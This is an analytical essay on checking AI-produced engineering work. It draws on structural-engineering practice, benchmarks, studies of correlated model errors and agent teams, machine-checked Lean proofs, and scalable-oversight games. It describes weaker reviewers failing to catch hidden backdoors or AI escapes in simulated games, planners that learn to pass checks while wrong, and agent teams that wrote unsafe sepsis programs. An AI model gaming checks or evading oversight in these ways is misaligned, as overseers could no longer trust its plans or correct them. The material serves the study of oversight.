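IStructE, the British professional institution for structural engineers, gives guidance in *Calculation models* on language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text and computer code. It advises engineers to check a model's output as they would a graduate's work, and not to rely on a model as an independent checker. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this advice, although one of the reasons given for it is out of date. AI systems now do routine structural calculations well, at least in software built for the job, but they do much worse on long design assignments. As checkers, they find some kinds of error nearly every time and others hardly ever.

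### The Institution's advice

The guidance compares a language model to an overconfident junior engineer who seldom asks for help. It advises engineers to give the model one small step at a time, such as calculating the bending resistance of a beam, and to ask for the clause and equation numbers behind each formula. They should then look these up, because models sometimes invent equations. Whoever used the model is responsible for the result. Once they issue the work for review, a chartered or licensed engineer must check it.

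The guidance has a stricter rule for British categories 2 and 3. The handover documents must record which model the designer used, and the checker should not use the same model or any tool that runs on it. Many firms' own AI tools are commercial models with little added, so two tools with different names may miss the same errors. The rule goes further than CG 300, which lets the design and checking teams run the same analysis program. It probably matters most in category 2, where the checkers may work for the designer's firm and would normally use the same in-house tool.

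Engineers can follow this rule only if they know which model their tools use. *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce, and Teams*, from the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), finds that firms commonly rely on AI features in software they already have. A supplier could change the model behind such a feature without telling the engineer.

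### Arithmetic is no longer the main weakness

The guidance also says that language models cannot reliably calculate, and advises engineers to ask a model for the method and have a person work through it. In support, it quotes a June 2025 ChatGPT answer warning that language models can make arithmetic mistakes because they predict text instead of calculating.

*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested the model Llama 3.3 on eight beam problems. When the model answered in prose, it could describe how beams behave, but its answers were unreliable. They became much more reliable when the model wrote a program for each problem and a computer ran it. Later that year, *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) sorted the errors that models made in engineering design tasks and found that pure computational errors were rare, at 9 per cent or less. Its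 other categories included missing engineering knowledge, violated design limits and invented formulas.

By April 2026, AI systems could analyse whole frames. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the work among several agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in steps. Some agents worked out the geometry, supports and loads from a written description, and others turned the result into input files for three standard analysis programs. The system tried each of 20 frames ten times in each program and succeeded at least nine times out of ten on every frame. One of its models, Llama 3.3, only translated the finished description into code.

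These frames had clear answers because they all had fixed bases and elastic members, and the descriptions stated every dimension and load. The test therefore does not show whether an AI system would choose the right supports for a real building, which the designer of the floor beam failed to do.

Errors in modelling a problem are now a bigger concern than errors in arithmetic. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), language models wrote simulations of mechanical systems. Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, which anyone can download, 9.9 per cent of tasks failed with an error that the user would see. In another 17.1 per cent, the simulation ran normally but was physically wrong, so nearly two-thirds of the failures came without a warning.

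Stewart's simulated designers left behind a similar mix of errors, mostly ones that looked normal. Now that computers do the arithmetic, more of the errors that reach a human checker will look normal. The guidance may therefore be wrong to have the model supply the method and the engineer do the sums. Its requirement that the checker already know the method is better protection.

### Work that looks finished

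An engineering analysis can fail at any step between the client's request and the final report. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could complete every step. Nine models each attempted 50 standard tasks three times, on structures such as beams, trusses and frames. An attempt succeeded only if every required part was right.

With general tools, the agents produced a model file in 87 per cent of attempts but got everything right in only 22 per cent. A client who took the file as a sign of success would have been wrong three times out of four. Most failures came from files that described the wrong structure.

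A specialised workflow raised full success to 83 per cent. It gave the agents guidance for each type of structure and tested the structural model before analysing it. It also made other changes, so the gain cannot be credited to any one feature. Even then, the AI models succeeded in all three attempts on only 67 per cent of the tasks, so a model that completes a task once may fail when it repeats it.

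*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system for designing structures that comply with a building code. Its calculation engine agreed with textbook solutions for simple beams to within 1 per cent, and with separate analyses of trusses and frames to within about 3 per cent. This is good evidence that the engine calculates correctly, but not that the system will pick the right clause of the code for an unusual joint.

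### Longer design tasks

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real drawings of bridges and tunnels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93 to 95 per cent of the questions about the drawings correctly, but did much worse at changing a design. In 19 tasks, each model received an existing sheet and new dimensions, such as a wider slab, and had to draw the new sheet. GPT-6 Astra got 48 per cent of the changed values right, and its score for the whole page was 6 points lower than if it had returned the old sheet unchanged.

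In one of these tasks, the beam on top of a bridge's end support became wider and skewed. GPT-6 Astra kept it rectangular, so it calculated one reinforcing bar as 7,902 millimetres long instead of 8,712. It also left another bar unchanged and got all the totals wrong. Across the tasks it removed 82 per cent of the outdated values, so it was fairly good at finding what a change affected, but it was poor at working out the consequences. Similarly, the engineers at the Hyatt approved the second rod without calculating its effect. The benchmark compares each new sheet with the designer's and does not test whether the structure is strong enough.

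The 85 assignments in *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to open-ended work. They cover structural, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering, and each requires a document or drawing that a client would pay for. In one, the AI system must correct a cost estimate by comparing a spreadsheet with drainage drawings, then write a memo explaining every change. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 50.6 per cent. It took about an hour per task and cost about $17.

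That score is an average of partial marks, so it does not mean that half the assignments were fit to issue. A design with 90 per cent of the marks could still contain a fatal error. On the other hand, an AI pipeline built nearly half of the tasks and kept redesigning them until a leading model no longer did well, which lowers the scores. Even these assignments are not fully open-ended, because the graders had a list of required findings or a formula for judging cost.

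*EngiWorld* (2026) tested agents in professional engineering software. The best scores were 45.1 for computer-aided design and 35.8 for building information modelling, which produces detailed three-dimensional models of buildings. In nearly every type of task, failed runs took 1.7 to 4 times as many steps as successful ones, so telling the reviewer that a run was unusually long could be a useful warning.

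### AI as the checker

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents review construction documents. Experts planted realistic errors in public drawing sets, such as a reference to a detail that did not exist. The table gives the lowest and highest scores out of 100 among four models, each tested with and without extra tools for reading documents.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
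|---|---|---|
| Find sheets that do not match the index | 71 | 98 |
| Find references that lead nowhere | 61 | 84 |
| Find conflicts between drawings and the written specification | 26 | 72 |
| Check that notes describe the parts they point to | 0 | 43 |
| Check suppliers' submissions against the drawings and specification | 7 | 23 |

The first two tasks have clear answers and mainly take patience, while the last one calls for engineering judgement. It resembles the shop drawing review that failed at the Hyatt. The agents raised many false alarms on this last task. Some of the low score may reflect disagreement about what counts as a problem, since Mankodiya and colleagues acknowledge that the task is partly subjective. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's results on reading drawings suggest that newer models would do better on at least some of these tasks.

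*From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared AI checkers with a fixed program that tests whether recorded results support the claims in research papers. All received the same evidence, which contained 553 planted faults. The program found every fault, and an AI judge found 61.8 per cent. A second AI judge, which had a calculator, found 57.7 per cent, which again suggests that arithmetic was not the difficulty. In 26 cases, a judge calculated a margin of the right size but gave it the wrong sign. In the floor beam example, the same mistake would turn a demand of 180 and a capacity of 165 into a margin of 15 to spare, when the beam is 15 short.

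None of the checkers raised a false alarm on the 19 sound cases, but 19 is too few to be reassuring. A checker that wrongly rejected 10 per cent of sound cases would still have about a one in seven chance of accepting all 19. The faults also came from only two papers and one engineering program, and were of a kind that fixed rules can express. Many structural checks can also be written as fixed rules. The stiffener rule in Minneapolis, for example, needs no judgement, and a simple program would have applied it to every plate.

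AI checkers can still be useful where no such rule exists. In the mechanics tests, the best commercial model found human errors in the tasks and reference answers, about as many as it made itself in the easier simulations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 17 tasks in finite element analysis, got its best observed results when one agent wrote the code and another tested it. It concluded that agents also need numerical checks that come from an outside source and can be justified independently. It proposed judging an agent's tests by whether they accept sound programs and catch deliberate errors, which measures both false alarms and checking efficiency.

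### Different models, same mistakes

The Institution's rule against sharing a model assumes that a different model will make different mistakes. Two studies from 2025 cast doubt on this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Across 71 models, the average was 60 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

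If a client compared two models' answers, the models would disagree on only 40 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. On the other 60 per cent, they would give the same wrong answer, which would look like confirmation. These figures don't measure how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement on all questions and then removed the part that accuracy alone would explain:

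similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would agree on about 65 per cent by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.4. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

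Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. As a model improves, such questions make up a growing share of its apparent errors, which could exaggerate the trend. But errors in the key are unlikely to explain all of the agreement among weaker models.

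Shared errors also distort the marks when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, so any mistake a model shared with the grader was marked correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 41 per cent against the Llama's 51.

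These studies used models that have since been replaced, and structural calculations are not multiple choice. Two models that make unrelated slips will hardly ever get the same wrong bending moment, so matching figures are better evidence against slips than matching multiple-choice answers are. But two models that both wrongly assume rigid ends will get the same wrong answer, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers took the same shortcut.

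In a small example from 2026, ten AEC-Bench tasks could be solved only by following a line on a drawing from a note to the part it described. Three of the four models, which came from two companies, failed all ten, so having one of those three check another's work on these tasks would have added nothing.

The Institution's rule is still sensible, because a model asked the same question twice will often repeat its mistake. But using a model from a different company may not help much. Among Kim's 71 models, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. In the larger set the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added another 8. An engineer who balances the forces by hand is probably more independent of the first model than a second model would be.

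### Human reviewers

The Institution's advice depends on human reviewers, and surveys give some idea of what they do. According to a summary in IStructE's *The Structural Engineer*, the Institution's 2026 Digital Engineering Survey found wide use of spreadsheets, building information modelling, finite element analysis and automated design software. The summary does not mention AI. In an American survey reported in NCSEA's *A Transformative Era*, almost 30 per cent of respondents used AI tools weekly or daily.

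Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI, But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports on engineers in several fields, 52 per cent of whom said they checked AI output with quick manual calculations. Another 29 per cent said they consulted textbooks or manuals. Only 9 per cent thought AI improved accuracy, while 71 per cent said it saved time.

A quick manual calculation resembles an overview check, which catches gross slips better than wrong assumptions. AI-written work contains fewer gross slips than it used to, so these checks may be becoming less useful. Surveys also record only what engineers say they do. A firm could learn more by testing its own checkers on AI-written calculations with planted errors, as researchers did with wind loads in 1985, and recording the errors found, the false alarms and the time taken.

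AI can help a human reviewer, but how they divide the work matters. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) studied mathematical problems that people had translated into a language a computer can check. An error in the translation can make the computer check the wrong problem. AI reviewers found most of these errors, but people had to filter out the false alarms. The paper recommends running fixed checks first, then an AI review, then having people make the final decision.

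False alarms can use up the time that the AI saves. If a tool flags 40 items and 36 of them are sound, a reviewer who takes ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm spends six hours on them and will probably be less careful by the end.

A larger danger is that the reviewer looks only at what the AI has flagged. Suppose the AI finds 60 per cent of the errors and a person working alone finds 70 per cent. If the person examines only the flagged items, at least the 40 per cent that the AI missed will remain. If the person checks the whole design before reading the AI's list, only 12 per cent will remain (0.4 × 0.3), provided that the two miss errors independently. This saves less time, but it keeps the AI's list from influencing what the person looks for.

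Reviewers also need to have learned the work themselves. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests that a senior engineer review any design an AI produces. It warns that younger engineers may end up less skilled if firms give AI the tasks that graduates used to do, and recommends keeping these tools from the most junior staff until they have shown they understand the process. This would slow some firms down, but those graduates will be the senior engineers reviewing designs in twenty years.

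### Teams of agents

Developers also use teams of AI agents in which some agents review the work of others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the job among eight programming agents.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

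With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's safety on one job is therefore a poor guide to its safety on another.

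The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Agents tended to keep to the part they had been given. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis job, but explained the gap on the news job less clearly. People made similar assumptions about the plates in Minneapolis and the connections at the Hyatt.

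The next table shows how much some changes improved the teams' sepsis programs, averaged over the models.

| Change | Extra share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 |
| One agent as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, whoever had written it. How well this worked varied by model. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This combination resembles an Approval in Principle plus a checker with the power to act, a power Tapper lacked in Christchurch.

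Review by other agents, whether fellow programmers, dedicated reviewers or the manager, did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. One possible reason is that they approved the work one part at a time, so nobody had to judge the finished program. They also ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed, so they may have had the same blind spots. Telling each of the eight programming agents that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

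The study concerns a choice between conflicting goals and does not measure how many known errors a team finds. It covers only Anthropic's models. Another Claude model read the transcripts to judge whether the agents had noticed the harm, and it already had each program's results. It had to quote evidence for each finding, but hindsight may still have influenced its judgments, as it can influence investigators after a collapse.

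## Which lessons still hold when the planner is more capable than the checker?

The lessons that hold best concern who sets the criteria, what evidence comes with the plan, and who can stop the work. Recalculating a design from scratch holds up less well, because it needs a checker who could have produced the design. A checker can still verify a plan written by a more capable AI system if the plan comes with evidence that is easy to test. Structural engineering and mathematics both offer examples, but for most practical plans such evidence covers only part of what could go wrong.

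### Five conditions behind the analogy

The argument from analogy is simple. Independent checks find many serious errors in structural designs. An AI-written plan resembles a structural design, since it is a long technical document that someone must approve before others act on it. Independent checks should therefore find many serious errors in AI-written plans. This follows only if the review of the plan shares the conditions that make structural checks work, and there are at least five:

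1. The checker is about as competent as the designer.
2. The designer's errors are honest.
3. The parties agree the criteria beforehand.
4. The plan is finite and does not change after the check.
5. Someone answers for it.

Equal competence matters most when the two sides disagree. Suppose a planner gets 99 per cent of plans right and a checker, working alone, reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 plans, the checker will wrongly dispute about 99 sound ones and rightly dispute about 9 bad ones. The planner is therefore right in 11 disputes out of 12, and a checker who notices this will soon start deferring to the planner. If the two were equally competent, each would be right in about half of their disputes, and both would have a reason to look for the cause of the disagreement.

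A less able checker can still find some errors. An engineer of lesser standing than Cooper could have found the error in the Quebec Bridge's weight.

Honest errors are easier to find because nobody has hidden them from the checker. FIGG's engineers wanted their bridge to stand, so they had no reason to hide errors. A planner trained against a particular check may learn to pass it even when its plan is wrong. Checking efficiency measured on honest errors would then overstate the protection, and we can't estimate by how much from structural records. The closest case, the disputed signature in Bangkok, is still unresolved.

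Agreed criteria are the easiest condition to restore. A request to an AI planner is often only a sentence or two, and the planner fills in the rest. If the planner also decides what counts as success, a check can show only that the plan meets the planner's own standard. People can avoid this by writing the criteria first, as British highway engineers do in the Approval in Principle.

It is harder to keep an AI-generated plan unchanged after it has been checked. An AI system that carries out its own plan may revise it every few minutes, and any revision could introduce a serious flaw, as the change from one rod to two did at the Hyatt. Plans also branch, so one with ten yes-or-no decision points describes up to 1,024 courses of action, and a checker who reads it once has not examined them all.

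An AI system has no licence to lose, so responsibility for its plan falls on whoever approves it. That gives the approver a strong reason to check the plan but not the ability to do so, and if nobody on the staff understands the plan, a manager's signature only settles who will take the blame.

### When checking is easier than designing

Most people need several minutes with a pencil to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Confirming that 83 × 97 works takes less than a minute, no matter who or what found the answer. But 8,053 has no such factors, and the obvious way to confirm this is to try dividing it by all 24 prime numbers up to 89.

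It is easy to check a claim that something exists when the planner supplies it, but hard to check a claim that nothing is missing. A structural design depends on both kinds of claim. Once someone has drawn a load path, a checker can easily test whether it can carry the load. It is harder to confirm that the bridge can't fail in some other way, and the designers of the box girders and the Minneapolis gusset plates were wrong to think theirs couldn't.

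Checking a design can be harder than producing it. An engineer who chooses a simple structure knows why each part is there, but someone checking another engineer's ingenious structure has to work out what each part is for. A more capable planner may produce more ingenious plans, so checking could become even harder relative to planning unless somebody asks for plans that are easy to check.

### A proof of safety that does not depend on who found it

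Structural engineers have a powerful result of the easy kind, the lower-bound theorem of plasticity. It applies to ductile structures, whose parts can stretch or bend a long way before breaking, without losing strength. If someone finds a set of internal forces that balances the loads everywhere and nowhere exceeds the structure's strength, the structure will not collapse under those loads, even if the real forces inside it are quite different. *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (2024), a teaching note, describes the method as trying to guess how the stresses are distributed. A capacity calculated this way is either correct or too low.

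The theorem holds because a ductile part that reaches its limit keeps carrying its maximum force while any further load shifts to parts with spare strength. If some arrangement of forces can carry the load, the forces will shift into one that does, and the structure will not collapse.

The same six-metre floor beam carries 20 kilonewtons per metre and, with a safety factor of 1.7, has to survive 34. This time stiff columns hold its ends, and an AI system proposes a light beam with a bending capacity of 80 kilonewton-metres throughout, including the end connections. For the forces to balance, the moment at each end plus the moment in the middle must equal *wL*²/8, which is 34 × 6² ÷ 8, or 153 kilonewton-metres, but this total can be split between them in any proportion.

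| Split tried | Moment at each end | Moment in the middle | Within the capacity of 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends free to turn | 0 | 153 | No |
| Ends rigid, nothing yielding | 102 | 51 | No |
| Equal split | 76.5 | 76.5 | Yes |

The equal split proves that the beam is strong enough in bending. The checker has to add two numbers, compare each with 80, and confirm that the columns can also resist 76.5. The other two splits fail, but that doesn't prove the beam is too weak. The checker doesn't need to know how the AI system arrived at the equal split or whether it understands beams.

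Finding a good set of forces for a large structure can be difficult. *Linear Programming and Structural Design* (Prager, 1957) reduced the design of ductile structures to linear programming, a standard method of finding the best solution that satisfies a list of simple constraints, but even simple structures could lead to large problems. A capable planner can do this search and leave the checker to add up the forces. According to *LISA*, which describes a European research project, British design rules have allowed the underlying approach for the bending of beams since 1947, and American rules since 1959.

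A check based on the lower-bound theorem also errs on the side of caution. *Reliability of Highly Redundant Plastic Structures* deals with structures that could fail in a very large number of ways. A calculation that includes only some of those ways overestimates the reliability, while one based on the theorem underestimates it. A checker who works from a list of possible failures is therefore biased towards approval, unlike one who verifies a balanced set of forces. The drawback is that the paper's bounds are not particularly close to the true reliability.

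The theorem depends on ductility. Suppose the end connections snap at 80 instead of yielding. Until something yields, the ends carry twice the moment that the middle does, so they reach 80 when the load is about 27 kilonewtons per metre. The connections then break, the middle has to carry 120 by itself, and the beam falls well before the load reaches 34. Concrete can fail almost as suddenly in shear, so the theorem would have been little help with the walls of Sleipner A and is little help with punching in transfer slabs.

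Buckling is another exception, because a part that buckles loses its strength before the steel yields. The proof therefore does not apply to the box girders of 1970, the chords at Quebec or the roof at Hartford. It also covers only the loads used in it. If the owner fills the room with archive shelving, somebody has to find a new set of forces for the new load.

The method can still show that a design for a brittle structure will fail. Any structure, brittle or ductile, can stand only if some set of internal forces balances the loads without exceeding the strength of any part. At the Hyatt and in Miami, comparing force with strength at a single connection would have been enough to reject the design.

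### Proofs that a machine can check

In 2026, AI systems began to prove famous theorems with arguments that few people could follow. Mathematicians could check the proofs because they were written in Lean, a computer language in which each step of a proof is a piece of code. A relatively small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the earlier ones. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

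OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced one such proof on 8 September. The proof shows that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found it in roughly 88 hours. Writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, which added about a fifth to the total.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct.

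The kernel has no mathematical insight, yet it verified work that nobody had fully understood. Understanding that work is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove outright.

The kernel could be wrong, and in July Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem. Checking a proof with separately written kernels reduces this risk. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two such kernels accepted the full proof.

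People still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. For other problems, whoever sets the problem writes the statement in a short file. A tool called *Comparator* confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, uses only the permitted assumptions and passes the kernel. Another of Alpöge's results, on distances between points in a plane, comes with such a file, so readers of *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* need to audit only that file, not the proof code.

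The short file serves the same purpose as an Approval in Principle, and it fails in the same way if the wrong party writes it. A participant in a Lean Zulip chat warned that generating these files automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI is an "easy trap". Careless wording is also a risk. *Comparator*'s documentation describes a challenge that is meant to establish whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false but leaves the form of the answer open. A solver can reply that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true, and the kernel will accept this. The documentation requires another verifier, possibly a human, for such challenges.

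Even a carefully worded theorem may not be the one people wanted. In OpenAI's result, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem includes versions that allow such a force, and OpenAI proved two of them, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* still questioned whether this was enough. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that in November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that speeds can also grow without limit when no force acts. Both theorems are correct, but a kernel cannot determine which one answers the question a reader had in mind.

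The Lean kernel also does not check the explanation that comes with a proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the argument factorised the expression incorrectly. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. The researchers also found steps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper whose written version differs from the Lean version, although they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. A manager who approves an AI system's detailed instructions on the basis of a clear summary takes a similar risk, because the summary may describe a different plan.

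Most plans cannot have this kind of proof. Mathematicians can define a prime number completely, but a building plan refers to real cables and bolts, and a kernel cannot check that the cable in the wall is the one on the drawing.

### What happens when the reviewer has to judge

Where no proof is available, a weaker reviewer has to decide whether to believe a stronger system. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it through games between language models, in which a reviewer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They used the Elo ratings familiar from chess. If the reviewer's rating at the game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the chance that the reviewer wins is

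1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A reviewer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Ratings at a particular game can differ from general ability, so the researchers measured how game ratings changed with general ability. The table gives their estimates of the reviewer's success rates when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

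| Game | What the reviewer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Reviewers' success rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger. Debate worked best because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight where the reviewer starts with an advantage and extra ability helps the reviewer more than the opponent.

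The estimates come from a theory of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose skill at the game rises in line with general ability, the opponent leads by 400 points, and the rules favour the reviewer by enough to cancel that lead. A direct check then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. If the rules favour neither side, a direct check succeeds only 9 per cent of the time, and adding the intermediate model reduces this to 6 per cent. A chain of reviewers therefore helps only if each step favours the reviewer.

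These figures are too pessimistic for a planner that makes only honest mistakes, because the opponents in the games were trying to win. They may be too optimistic in other ways, because the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans and acting out an escape in a story is very different from attempting one. The models are also old by now. The games are better evidence of which kinds of review work than of how often any of them would succeed on a real plan.

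Results from 2026 are mixed. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study of AI teams, review by other agents did not reliably make the work safer. A result from mathematics is more encouraging. OpenAI describes the system behind its Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, yet when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about particular passages, it identified a mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in about three minutes each time. This was easier than judging the proof, because GPT-6 Astra only had to compare two documents and the researchers had told it where to look. It had also produced the Lean version itself. Still, comparison seems a promising job for a weaker reviewer, and Hanson recommended it to structural engineers for similar reasons.

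### A hospital's new power supply

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system more capable than its own engineers to plan its move to a new electrical supply. The figures are invented. Twelve distribution boards feed the building. If the grid fails, two 1,000-kilowatt standby generators take over the essential equipment. That equipment needs 900 kilowatts, so either generator is enough. Batteries keep intensive care running for 30 minutes.

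Patients could die if the plan is wrong, so it needs the equivalent of a British category 3 check, done by a separate organisation. The hospital should choose and pay that organisation itself instead of leaving this to the supplier of the AI system. If the checkers use AI, it should be a different model from the one that produced the plan.

Before anyone prompts the planner, the hospital's engineers and intensive-care staff write the criteria, and the checker agrees to them. Both generators must be ready throughout. No board that feeds essential equipment may be without power for more than 15 minutes, and the crew must be able to undo any step within 10 minutes. The planner may suggest more criteria but may not remove any.

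The checker builds its independent model by measuring the load on every board for two weeks, using meters that the planner cannot alter. The planner must supply a table that shows which source feeds each board at every stage and how much capacity is left if a source fails. This table is like the balanced set of forces in a structural design. The planner may find the sequence by any method, because the checker only has to add up the loads and compare them with the capacities.

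The Florida bridge fell at a stage of construction that nobody had checked, so the table has to cover every stage. If the crew moves one board a night in a fixed order, the hospital passes through 13 settled arrangements, including the first and last, and 12 brief ones in which a board is disconnected. The checker examines all 25 with the grid working, with the grid down, and with the grid down and one generator broken, which makes 75 cases. If the planner could change the order as it went, the settled arrangements alone would number 4,096.

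Checkers need a separate list of the connections between systems. Suppose the seventh board feeds the pump that refills the generators' small fuel tanks. The pump uses so little power that it hardly shows in the load table, and the drawings don't mark it as essential. The plan disconnects this board for three hours, but the tanks hold only two hours of fuel. If the grid failed at the start of that work, both generators would stop after two hours. A checker who only added up the loads would miss this problem, because finding it requires asking what each generator needs to run.

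Any change to the order, the connections or the time limits cancels the approval of every later stage, and the checker must sign again before those stages can go ahead. If a measured load is more than 10 per cent above the prediction, work stops until someone outside the planning team has explained why. This rule would also have helped at Hartford.

An engineer at the switchboard and a senior nurse in intensive care can each stop the work without having to prove the plan is wrong. Halting halfway through a step might be dangerous, so stopping means going back to the last settled arrangement, and the plan must set out how to do that.

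The structural method becomes less reliable in the seconds after a failure. A ductile beam at its limit keeps carrying its load, but an overloaded circuit breaker cuts the power, and the load may pass to another breaker and trip that too. Motors also draw several times their normal current as they start. A generator with 100 kilowatts to spare could therefore fail if the lifts and the cooling plant restarted together, even though the load table still balanced. The forces in a column can likewise balance when it is about to buckle.

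It fails more completely when nobody can follow the planner's reasons. Suppose the plan moves intensive care on the first night, when the crew has the least practice, and the planner claims that this is safest for reasons that neither the engineers nor the checker can follow. The plan meets every criterion and the table adds up. A structural checker could send an unfamiliar part to a laboratory to have its strength tested, but there is no such test for the quality of an argument. The reviewers can confirm that the plan meets their criteria, but not that the criteria cover whatever the planner has noticed or got wrong.

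### What the precautions cost

All of these precautions restrict the planner. One objection is that a hospital gives up much of the benefit of a more capable AI if it accepts only plans that its own engineers and checkers can verify.

For simpler plans, the objection is weaker than it looks, because a capable planner can find evidence that is easy to check. In the beam example, a checker who knew only the split with free ends would demand a capacity of 153, but would approve a beam with about half that capacity if the planner supplied the equal split. OpenAI's agents did not have to settle for an easier theorem to produce a proof that the kernel could check.

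Working in stages takes longer and costs more. Suppose twelve nights of work cost £180,000, a single weekend would cost £60,000, and losing power in intensive care would do harm equivalent to £100 million. The extra £120,000 is worth paying if it lowers the chance of such a loss by more than about one in 830. The planner might object that twelve nights with a half-moved system would expose patients to more danger than one weekend. This could be true, and the checker can test it by adding up the hours in each plan when a single failure would cut off power to a patient. Some steps, such as scrapping the old switchboard, cannot be undone, and the hospital should leave those until the new supply has run for some months.

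Physical tests don't depend on anyone understanding the plan. For example, cutting the grid supply to an empty wing would show what happens when the motors restart, which the load table can't show. The result holds only for conditions like those during the test, but testing takes away almost none of the AI plan's speed or ingenuity.

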